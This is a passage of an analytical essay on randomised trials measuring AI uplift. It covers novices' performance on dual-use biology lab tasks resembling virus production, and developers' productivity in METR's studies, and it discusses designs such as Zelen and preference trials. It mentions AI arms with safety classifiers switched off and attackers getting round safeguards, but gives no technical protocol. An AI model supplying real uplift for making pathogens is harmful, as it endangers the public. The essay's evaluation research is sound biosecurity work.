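AI helps novices a great deal when they work only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, whereas the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. Assignment was not fully random, because ten of the novices alternated between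 having AI and not having it. The tasks also did not require any manual work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried the same comparison in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 novices and a programme of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 77 novices to an arm allowed to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to an arm allowed only the internet.

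The participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure of success. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

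| Task | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical task, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

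The main result is compatible with AI either seriously hindering novices or greatly helping them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either arm succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in skill between people and in difficulty between tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that it helps at all. This is more informative than the main result, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The interval covers only uncertainty about the effect under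 the trial's conditions, so a gain of more than 2.6-fold for a novice working elsewhere would not contradict it.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 0.059 in a one-sided test for benefit, uncorrected for testing several tasks. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

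The AI arm also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as a positive trend that is not statistically significant, which seems fair.

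Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and 64 people in each arm met the attendance standard of roughly 35 sessions. Firewalls kept the control arm from using AI in the laboratory. The trial's rules also forbade controls from using AI for help elsewhere, but no firewall enforced this at home. Afterwards, two controls said they had used AI once, two said occasionally, 65 said never, and seven gave no answer. Even if all seven had used it, the total would be 11 of 76 controls, or 14%. Excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change the conclusions. Still, only five controls completed the core tasks, so secret use by one or two of them could have affected the result.

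### Which features of the trial change AI's measured effect

Many of the trial's conditions differ from a novice's usual working conditions. These differences distort the comparison only if they change success with AI and success without it by different amounts.

All participants received four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomised. Only the AI arm could then apply it, so the training probably made AI look more useful than it would be to untrained novices. This is conjecture, because nobody in the trial had AI without the training. The closest evidence, if anything, suggests the opposite, since people with more previous experience of AI gained somewhat less from access when growing cells, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

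Both arms were given a laboratory, so neither had to find premises, equipment or materials. This must have raised success in both arms, but its effect on the comparison depends on whether AI would have helped novices get a laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices succeed in such a laboratory without AI and 14% with it, but that only one novice in ten could get access to one without AI. If AI makes no difference to access, overall success is 1% without AI and 1.4% with it. The ratio is still 1.4, but the difference falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4. If AI doubles the chance of getting access, overall success with AI is 2.8%, and the ratio rises to 2.8.

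There is a little evidence that giving participants materials can hide a benefit of AI. In one of Zhang and colleagues' eight sets of tasks, everybody received the key scientific paper, and people with AI scored no better than those without it (53% against 58%). AI users did better on the other seven sets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed a search that AI would have helped with. But they also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for that set, so the comparison is weak.

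Scheduled and paid attendance kept people working who might otherwise have given up. Half of the AI arm had grown cells by day 31, and half of the internet arm by day 45. Someone who loses patience after a month would benefit more from that speed than someone paid to stay for eight weeks, so on this task the trial may have understated how much AI helps less persistent people. This is inferred from speed alone, because the trial did not vary how long participants had to stay. The trial could also have understated the benefit of AI on the harder tasks, if eight weeks was too short for most of the AI arm to turn its early progress into finished work. The trial also banned study at home, and it is unclear which arm would have gained more from it.

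Participants could read online forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging, so novices without AI couldn't ask people for advice as they ordinarily would. If AI mainly replaces that advice, the restrictions hurt the control group more and the trial overstated AI's benefit. If novices need a knowledgeable person to spot the AI's mistakes, the restrictions hurt the AI group more. The first seems more likely for simple questions and the second for assembling DNA, where the models made confident errors, but this trial doesn't establish either.

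The models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This affected only the AI arm and can only have made the AI more useful than the public versions. The error was probably small in 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models had safeguards, and 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication in their written responses that they had trouble getting past them. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, however, and companies have changed their safeguards since.

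The effect of participants' motivation is the hardest to judge. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, which seems to mean staying to the end rather than succeeding. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a general average of 100. Higher scorers did better at growing cells, but did not clearly gain more or less from AI. Hong and colleagues did not test whether motivation mattered. More motivated people might question the AI harder and check its answers, which would increase its effect, or they might learn the techniques from videos and papers anyway, which would reduce it.

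How much participants used AI is a poor measure of their motivation, because people also ask more questions when they are stuck. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words), and heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This does not show that extra effort with AI is useless, because some heavy users may have been struggling to begin with.

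### The two arms' beliefs about AI

Participants knew which arm they were in. Between weeks 2 and 8, those in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping. In both arms, more participants named YouTube as helpful than named any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues take the AI users' growing doubts as a sign of the models' limits, because both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout. That is plausible, although the training may have raised hopes that would have faded anyway. The controls' growing faith in AI is not evidence that it works. They were struggling with difficult tasks and could easily imagine that AI would have solved their problems. Outside a trial, they could have tested that belief by using it.

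These beliefs might have led controls who felt deprived to stop trying, which would make AI look too useful, and disappointed AI users to stop consulting it, which would make its effect smaller. There is little sign that controls stopped trying. Average self-rated effort was 5.7 in both arms in the first week, and 5.4 in the internet arm and 5.1 in the AI arm in the last. Twelve people in the internet arm and 13 in the AI arm fell short of the attendance standard. If disappointed users did turn away from AI, ordinary users would probably do the same after similar experience, so an estimate of AI's effect in ordinary use should include that reduction.

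### Typical users and determined users

People want the trial to answer two different questions. A company may want to know what typical novices can do with AI now, when they use it as they please and give up when they like. A security official may care more about what a determined person could do if they prepared carefully, had months to spare and were willing to break the rules. The trial's conditions only partly suit either question.

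| Condition | For typical users now | For a determined user |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours of AI training | More than many people have had | Far less than they could get |
| Supplied laboratory | Much easier than starting alone | Suitable only if they already have a laboratory |
| 39 scheduled sessions, no study at home | More persistence than most would show | Less time than they could spend |
| No contact with other people | Less help than most could find | Realistic for someone working in secret, but not for a group |
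| Safety classifiers off | Fewer obstacles than in public products | Realistic if they can get round the safeguards |
| Students paid by the hour | Reasonable for students, less so for others | A weak substitute for an attacker's motives |
| Average success rate | The right measure | The most successful people matter more |

Hong and colleagues caution that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the table supports this. Some conditions, such as the training and the missing classifiers, favour the AI arm more than ordinary life would, but a determined person would take more time and preparation than the trial allowed. Nobody knows the size of these errors, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

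Novices using AI can score well below what the models score alone on written tests. On a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 25% with AI, while models working alone scored 49%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so the average novice score understates what someone who has learned when to trust AI could achieve. The exception was a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found those questions online, which may account for some of that advantage.

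A chatbot cannot do the laboratory tasks alone, so there is no equivalent comparison for them. This makes it hard to tell whether participants failed because they used the models badly or because the models could not help with manual work. The wrong DNA sequences suggest a limit of the models. However, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the models to examine, which suggests that these participants did not use all the help available.

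The success rate is also a poor guide to how determined users would do, because they can keep trying. If one person in a thousand could succeed only with AI, a trial with 77 people in the AI arm would probably include no such person, yet that person might be the one who matters. People with some training are a concern too. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers get more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, a result for beginners is no reason to worry less about people with some training.

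Even a clear result would need several further inferences to become an estimate of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future fivefold improvement in such a trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That forecast is a judgement, not a measurement, but the difference between fivefold and twofold is a reason not to read a success ratio as a ratio of risks.

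### A pilot study and its case against hypothesis tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five were randomly assigned to use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five to use only the internet. This pilot was published before Active Site's trial, although Hindustan Times calls Active Site's the first randomised trial of AI help for novices in a laboratory.

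| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts gave brief guidance to people who were stuck, and the gap narrowed at the second attempt. This fits the idea that human help can replace AI help, and that Active Site's ban on outside contact therefore made AI look more useful. But the gap shrank by only one person, and people could also have learned from their first attempt.

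Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should not aim for statistical significance, because participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. In an early version of their study, a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak frequently told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model largely avoided this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. From such observations, researchers can identify safeguards that nobody would think of from a success rate, such as having the model refuse to explain how to operate particular equipment.

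Romero-Severson and colleagues make a good case for description but a weaker one against testing. Differences between people are a reason to randomise and to recruit more participants. However closely researchers watch someone work with AI, they cannot see what that person would have done without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues also think nobody currently needs a simple yes or no from these studies, but AI companies use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Active Site's trial shows that researchers can both describe and test. Its random assignment made the comparison fair, and its record of 22 steps revealed progress that the main measure missed.

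Based on the pilot, its researchers also recommended using tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because easier tasks leave little room for AI to help. Active Site's core tasks met that condition, but almost nobody completed them with AI either. A useful task must also be feasible with AI, and researchers can hardly know whether a task meets both conditions before running the trial.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think it is probably impossible to recruit a truly representative group. Researchers could use pay to reproduce an attacker's drive, but this might attract people interested mainly in the money. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests that the number of people given AI should be one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can notice a kind of success that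 occurs about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing such a success at least once is 63%, and seeing it would not show that AI was responsible. The rule is better suited to finding out which successes are possible than to measuring how much AI changes their likelihood.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone can run such a study for every new model. They suggest using a few large trials to find out where AI helps, and then turning those points into automated tests. Active Site's timetable supports their concern, since two new models came out during the trial's eight weeks and the results appeared six months after the last session. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, so novices could now gain considerably more than 1.4-fold, but as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models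 released that year.

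## Trial designs that measure or reduce the effects of enrolment

Repeating Active Site's trial with newer models would update its estimate, but would not show how much the supplied laboratory, the wage and the fixed sessions affected the result, because every participant had all three. Researchers have to vary a part of enrolment to measure its effect, or leave that part out to avoid the effect. For example, they can vary participants' beliefs by changing the odds of treatment, comparing a public lottery with a computer draw, or telling participants what result the researchers expect.

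| Design | What researchers leave to chance | Means they can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional trial | Treatment | Y(1,1) and Y(1,0) |
| Solomon four-group design | Treatment and, separately, measurement | All four, if s refers only to measurement |
| Zelen's design with single consent | Who gets an offer of treatment, before anyone consents | Y(1,1) and Y(0,0) |
| Adapted Zelen design | Which members of an observational study get an offer | Y(1,1) and Y(1,0), without reactions to missing out |
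| Covert field experiment | Treatment, during ordinary operations | Y(0,1) and Y(0,0) |
| Two-stage preference trial | Whether people choose their treatment or have it assigned | Y(1,1) and Y(1,0), separately by preference |
| Staggered rollout | Nothing, or the order in which people get access | Y(0,1) and Y(0,0), for different people at a given time |

### Randomising measurement as well as treatment

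A Solomon four-group design separately randomises who gets the treatment and who completes a baseline assessment, such as a questionnaire. If s stands for that assessment alone, researchers can observe all four groups and calculate the interaction between treatment and assessment directly.

*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies of this kind. In one, health educators visited Cherokee women at home to encourage cervical screening, after a random selection of the women had answered a 96-item interview. In another, Norwegian students trained to teach their peers about sex, some after completing an 80-item questionnaire. This second study is the example given earlier, in which a questionnaire made adolescents more receptive to an intervention.

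| Outcome | Baseline assessment | With the intervention | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening | Yes | 71% | 65% | +6 points |
| Cervical screening | No | 76% | 63% | +13 points |
| Condom use | Yes | 70% | 51% | +19 points |
| Condom use | No | 43% | 52% | −9 points |

A conventional trial would have interviewed all the women and found a benefit of 6 points, while a health service that sent educators without interviewers might have achieved 13. But chance could explain the gap, because a 95% confidence interval for the interaction, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −20 to +5 points. The interaction for condom use is much larger, at 28 points, but it comes from a subgroup of 403 students. Dropout also seems to have differed between the groups, and the pattern had weakened after a year. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were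 too few good studies to say whether baseline assessments bias trials.

The Solomon design's main drawback is that it needs a large sample. A treatment effect compares two averages, each over half the participants, while the interaction combines four averages, each over a quarter. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. Detecting an interaction as big as the treatment effect takes four times as many participants as detecting the treatment effect itself, and detecting one half that size takes sixteen times as many. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* describes a Solomon study that recruited 120 students and had final results for 107. With groups that small, a confidence interval for the interaction extends about 0.76 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the study could detect only a very large interaction.

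Researchers could randomise other parts of enrolment in the same way. METR could have switched off the screen recorder for a random half of the tasks in each condition and relied on reported times for those tasks. This would have tested whether recording kept developers from getting distracted while the AI worked. It would not have shown how developers behave outside a trial, because they would still have been paid and known about the study. Researchers also have to measure the final outcome for everyone, so they cannot test the effect of that measurement this way.

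A full Solomon design is often too expensive, so *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* suggests that researchers who suspect a problem consider nesting a smaller study in the main trial. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* warns about trials that measure one arm more than the other, which often happens when the treatment is software that collects data. Trials of AI assistance can easily have this problem, since only people with AI produce chat logs. Recording both arms' screens in the same way would reduce the imbalance at little cost.

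### Control groups that do not know about the treatment

In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed assigning patients at random before asking for their consent. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, describe two versions. With double consent, patients in each arm learn only about their own treatment, and accept or decline it. With single consent, only patients assigned to the new treatment hear about it, and the controls continue their usual care, generally without learning of the trial. In both versions, researchers compare all patients by original assignment, including those who declined.

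*The adapted Zelen was a feasible design to trial exercise* describes a third version, for survivors of myeloma, a blood cancer. Everyone first consented to an observational study of lifestyle. The researchers then randomised them without telling them and approached only the treatment group again, to offer an exercise programme.

The single-consent version has a drawback that is easy to miss. It compares treated people who know about the study with controls who do not:

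E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] = E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

The first term on the right is the effect in ordinary life. The second is the whole effect of enrolment on treated people, and nothing in the control arm cancels it. In the earlier example, a task takes 10 hours without AI and 8 with it in ordinary work. The table shows how many hours AI would appear to save if everyone accepted the offer of AI.

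| What enrolment does | Conventional trial | Single consent | Adapted design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 hour off both arms | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Makes controls who know they missed out speed up to 7.5 hours | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes 1 hour off the AI arm only | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The true saving is 2 hours throughout. Keeping controls unaware of the study removes their rivalry or disappointment, but it also means they do not undergo the measurement that the treated group does. The adapted design is better on both counts, because all its participants know they are being studied and the controls do not know what they missed. None of the three designs corrects a reaction that occurs only in people who have access to AI.

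In the single-consent version, researchers must also find eligible people and measure outcomes from existing records, because they cannot advertise for participants or interview controls without revealing the study. Refusals dilute the measured effect, as non-use does in any trial of access. Zelen thought researchers could extrapolate from those who accept to everyone eligible, but Simon and colleagues reject this because people who decline might have benefited less or more than those who accept. Alibaba's experiment supports their caution, since the agents who used the assistant least were also the ones whose ratings fell when they had access to it.

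The ethical objection is that researchers experiment on people who have not agreed to it. US rules for government-funded research allow random assignment before consent if it adds no more than minimal risk, the study would be impracticable otherwise, nobody's rights or welfare suffer, and participants get further information afterwards where appropriate. Simon and colleagues argue that studies most often meet these conditions when some people are offered something extra and everybody else's care stays the same. Telling controls about the offer would then bring them no benefit and might upset them. *A Web-Based Intervention (MotivATE) to Increase Attendance* describes a trial at an eating disorder service that used single consent partly because disappointed controls might miss their assessment appointments, which could endanger their health.

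That addresses the concern about harm, but many patients also expect a say in whether they are part of an experiment, even a harmless one. Simon and colleagues accept that a study can comply with the regulations and still be unethical, and they leave researchers and ethics boards to weigh its public benefit against patients' loss of autonomy.

METR could not have used Zelen's design, because its trial took AI away from people who already had it. Simon and colleagues think that taking a normally available treatment away from people without their consent would probably break the rules. In any case, a programmer would notice that she could no longer use AI. The design suits a new tool that nobody in the control group has yet.

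### Experiments inside ordinary operations

In a covert field experiment, nobody in either arm knows about the study, so the researchers compare Y(0,1) with Y(0,0). In one such experiment, a firm's employees received flu-vaccination reminders with randomly varied wording. If nobody finds out about the study and one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, the comparison estimates the effect of treatment in ordinary life for the people included.

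Asking for consent before treatment can remove the effect that researchers want to study. *Changing the default for tobacco-cessation treatment in an inpatient setting* describes a trial that either offered hospital patients help to stop smoking or gave it to them unless they declined. A consent form would have made every patient opt in to the trial first, so the researchers asked for consent only after treatment.

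Professionals may also work differently if they know they are in a trial. *A qualitative study exploring the acceptability of the McNulty-Zelen design* reports interviews with general practice staff about a version of Zelen's design for testing professional training. Some said that knowing they were in a trial might make them "try harder", and several might have refused training linked to research because they expected extra paperwork. Offering the training without mentioning a trial therefore also shows how many practices would accept it outside a trial.

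An employer could test a new AI assistant without enrolling anyone by switching it on for a random half of its staff. Staff would know whether they had the assistant but not that anyone was comparing them. Those without it might still resent missing out, though this can happen in any gradual rollout. The researchers could use only outcomes that the firm already records, and they could not ask staff what they thought of the assistant without drawing attention to the comparison. They would also need an ethics board to accept the lack of consent. This is easier to justify for a writing assistant than for laboratory work with biological materials, where the people doing the work need close supervision.

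### Randomising who may choose

Someone who wants AI may benefit from it more than someone who avoids it. A two-stage preference trial can measure the effect on each group separately. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) explains the method. Researchers first randomise participants to a choice arm or a random arm. People in the choice arm pick their treatment, and a second random draw assigns treatments in the random arm.

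Suppose a large group of programmers all do the same task. In the choice arm, 60% choose to use AI and 40% work without it, and both groups average 7 hours. In the random arm, people required to use AI average 7.4 hours, and people forbidden to use it average 9.4.

The random arm contains the same mix of preferences as the choice arm, because chance decided who went into each. Its average of 7.4 hours with AI must therefore combine the 60% who would have chosen AI, at 7 hours, with the 40% who would not, at some unknown time x:

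0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × x = 7.4, so x = 8.

The same reasoning gives the time y that people who prefer AI take when they cannot have it:

0.6 × y + 0.4 × 7 = 9.4, so y = 11.

| Programmers | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose AI (60%) | 7 | 11 (calculated) | −4 |
| Would choose to work without it (40%) | 8 (calculated) | 7 | +1 |
| Everyone | 7.4 | 9.4 | −2 |

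AI saves four hours for the people who want it and adds one hour for those who do not. Comparing AI users with non-users in the choice arm would have shown no difference, because the people who chose AI work more slowly than the others without it. Average time is 7 hours under a policy of free choice, 7.4 hours if everyone must use AI and 9.4 hours if nobody may.

Walter and colleagues summarise such results with a preference effect, which is half the difference between the two groups' treatment effects. Here it is −2.5 hours. They also allow for people with no preference, who made up 69% of the choice arm in their medical example. Researchers randomise these people within the choice arm and subtract their contribution before solving for the unknown times.

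METR already had two of the three conditions that this calculation needs. Tasks where AI was allowed worked like a choice arm, because developers could decide whether to use it. Comparing free choice with a ban is enough to find the effect for people who choose AI. As described earlier, we divide the effect of access (2.4 hours) by the rate of use (0.6), which gives 4 hours. To find the effect for everybody else, METR would have needed a third condition in which developers had to use AI.

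The estimates become unreliable when one preference is rare. If the 7.4-hour average is wrong by 0.2 hours, the calculated time of 8 hours is wrong by 0.5 hours, because the calculation divides the error by 0.4, the share of programmers who avoid AI. If only 5% avoided AI, the same 0.2-hour error would make the calculated time wrong by 4 hours. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, the design will therefore be least informative about the people who avoid it.

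It also assumes that choosing a treatment does not itself change the outcome. *The effect of patients' preference on outcome*, on a trial of wart treatments, notes that patients who get the treatment they prefer may be more motivated, while others may become demoralised. Suppose programmers who chose AI took 6.5 hours because they were pleased to have the choice, but would have taken 7 if assigned AI. The calculation would then give 8.75 hours instead of 8 for the people who avoid AI. The 11 hours may also partly reflect disappointment at losing AI.

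Everyone in a preference trial is still enrolled, so researchers learn nothing directly about Y(0,1) or Y(0,0), but the design could lead participants to withhold fewer tasks. *Taking a chance* compares trial designs by how likely patients are to get the treatment they want. If METR let developers choose whether to use AI on half their tasks and banned it on half the rest, the chance of a ban would fall from one in two to one in four. At $150 an hour, the developer who values her time at $200 an hour would then submit tasks that take up to 13 times as long without AI, compared with 7 times under METR's design. At $50 an hour, her limit would rise only from 1.7 to 2.3. She would therefore submit the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it if she were paid $150 an hour, but still not if she were paid $50.

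### Staggered rollouts and usage records

Companies often introduce software to one group of staff or customers at a time. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called such rollouts an underused source of evidence and said they cost little, because companies cannot always give a product to everybody at once anyway. Nobody has to join a trial, so researchers can observe Y(0,1) among people who have the tool and Y(0,0) among people still waiting for it.

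The two groups may differ in ways that bias the comparison. Suppose a firm gives AI to one team in March and to another in June. Between February and April, the first team's average time per task falls from 10 hours to 8.5, and the second's falls from 11 to 10.5. Researchers would subtract the second team's improvement from the first's and conclude that AI saves 1 hour per task. That is correct only if the first team would also have improved by 0.5 hours without AI. If managers started with that team because it had just hired experienced people, and it would have improved by 1.2 hours anyway, AI saved only 0.3 hours.

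People may also change their behaviour before their turn comes. If the second team postpones its longest tasks until June, its average task time before June falls even though the team is not working faster, and AI looks less useful than it is. A firm can prevent the first problem by randomising the order of the teams, if there are enough of them, but it can prevent the second only if the teams do not know the schedule.

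Usage records are easier to get but harder to interpret. METR mentions an estimate from early 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, and there are also detailed transcripts of people working with AI. Such records show how much people use AI and for what, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. They are in effect the choice arm of a preference trial without the random arm. In the example above, they would show users and non-users both taking 7 hours, although AI saves its users 4 hours.

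### Checking a trial against ordinary records

Researchers can check whether a trial changed its participants' behaviour by comparing a choice arm with records of the participants' ordinary work. People in both settings decide for themselves whether to use AI, so the main difference is enrolment. Researchers can use the records this way even if the records cannot measure the effect of AI by themselves.

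Suppose project records show that, outside the trial, programmers who use AI take 7.5 hours for such a task and those who do not take 8. In the choice arm, both groups took 7 hours. Enrolment therefore shortened the task by half an hour with AI and by an hour without it. If these effects are the same for all programmers, the interaction is −0.5 − (−1), or +0.5 hours. The trial found that AI saves 2 hours on average, so it would save 2.5 hours in ordinary work.

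This correction may be wrong because the people who avoid AI may also be the ones who respond most to observation. The tasks also have to be comparable, and the records should come from the same season, since output can vary over the year, as it did at Hawthorne, where it fell every summer. Even a close match would not prove that enrolment had no effect, because harder tasks could offset faster work.

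Researchers can also use records to estimate how much work is missing from a trial. As defined earlier, q is the share of their work that METR's developers withheld, and x is the percentage of time that AI saves on that withheld work. Much open-source work is public, so researchers could estimate q by comparing the tasks that developers submitted with everything they finished in the same months. They still would not know x, but it cannot exceed 100%. If AI saves 6% on submitted tasks and does not slow developers down on the withheld ones, the saving over all their work lies between 5.4% and 15.4% when q is a tenth, and between 4% and about 37% when q is a third. Readers could therefore use q to judge whether the missing tasks could change the overall saving much.

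### METR's six alternatives

After its late-2025 trial, METR listed six other ways to study how AI affects developers' productivity. Each reduces some of the errors in that trial, but most introduce others.

| Alternative | What it reduces | What it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments | Withheld and abandoned tasks | Unusual pace and pay, and tasks postponed until the trial is over |
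| Observational data | Reactions to enrolment | Differences between people and tasks with and without AI |
| Questionnaires | Missing developers and tasks | Errors in people's estimates of their own speed |
| Fixed tasks | Withheld tasks and different choices of task | Artificial or unfamiliar work |
| Automated evaluations | All human reactions | No measurement of people's productivity |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Some selection of tasks, and carry-over between one person's tasks | More refusals and less precise estimates |

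METR expects shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance. Higher pay should lead developers to withhold fewer tasks, but a shorter experiment may not help, because developers can put off a task more easily for a week than for several months. A short trial could therefore lose more of the tasks on which AI helps most, unless developers must submit everything they do that week.

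Surveys can reach people who refuse to work without AI. But the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR hopes that better questions and records of how people spend their time will make self-reports more accurate. Surveys are also a good way to learn which tasks developers withheld, since developers only have to remember what they did.

If a trial set fixed tasks, developers could not withhold work or choose different work in each arm. They might also mind a ban on AI less if their own projects did not depend on the result. But METR's first trial was valuable partly because it tested experts on code they had known for years, and AI could probably help more with a set task on unfamiliar code. Automated evaluations are even further from the original question, because they measure what an AI agent can do alone. An agent that finishes a task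 in minutes may still save its user little time if she has to check everything.

When a trial randomises developers, each one uses AI for every task or for none. A developer who knows she will have AI for the whole study no longer needs to keep particular tasks from being assigned to the condition without it, and she cannot apply what she learned from AI to tasks done without it. METR recognises that more people would refuse to join, since they would risk losing AI for the whole study. Those who joined might also choose different tasks once they knew their arm, which would bias the comparison unless they had listed their tasks beforehand.

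Randomising developers instead of tasks would considerably reduce precision. METR's 57 developers did about 14 tasks each. If the standard deviation of average times between developers were half that of times between one developer's tasks, randomising developers would make the standard error about 2.1 times as large, and METR would need more than four times as many developers to compensate.

The most promising design combines a short, well-paid trial in which developers submit all their work with records of what the same people did before and after it. The trial would keep the random comparison, and the records would show how unusual the developers' work was during the trial. Neither would reveal much about developers who refuse to join on any terms.

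### What the 2026 guidelines cover

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, several of which concern participation. Under these guidelines, researchers should identify and address Hawthorne effects, novelty effects and differences in motivation between the arms. They should log effort, including active and idle time, and monitor whether people used AI as assigned. They should also state who among the participants, staff, graders and analysts knew the assignments, describe the setting and level of supervision, report how the sample compares with the target population, and track how many people they screened for each one they enrolled.

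An appendix on threats to validity also lists control participants who become demoralised or work harder to compete, and participants who guess the hypothesis. The guidelines include a template for stating results that specifies the population, task, kind of AI access, comparison and study period, with a warning that any claim beyond that scope needs more evidence.

These requirements would make most trial reports more informative, but they leave out much of what went wrong at METR. No guideline requires researchers to report what they paid participants or what the pay depended on. The guidelines cover people who drop out in detail, but not tasks that participants kept out of the trial. They also don't require a comparison with the same people's behaviour outside the trial. By design, the framework excludes observational studies and quasi-experiments, the main sources of such evidence.

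Some of the guidelines could increase the effects of enrolment. They recommend baseline tests, questionnaires about attitudes to AI, attention checks, screen recordings and having participants think aloud as they work. Each may be worthwhile, but a programmer who has to explain every step aloud is not working as usual, and the guidelines do not tell researchers to estimate how much difference this makes. They also suggest offering controls access to AI after the study. This is fair to the controls, but those who know about it in advance may save the tasks best suited to AI for later.

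The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research. It is presented as a starting point, so the missing items can still be added.

### What a trial report should state

To judge whether a result applies to ordinary use, a reader needs to know:

- how many people the researchers invited, how many declined or left, and whether they objected to losing AI;
- how much eligible work participants kept out of the trial, and how much they abandoned in each arm;
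- what participants earned, and whether pay depended on time, quality or completion;
- what they knew about the study's purpose and their own assignment, and when they learned it;
- what the researchers recorded or asked, and whether this differed between the arms;
- which tools, training and help each arm had, and which of these participants would have had anyway;
- whether using AI was optional or compulsory, and how often people used it in each arm and in their ordinary work;
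- the average outcome in each arm in its original units, as well as the difference;
- how the participants' work during the trial compared with their own work before and after it.
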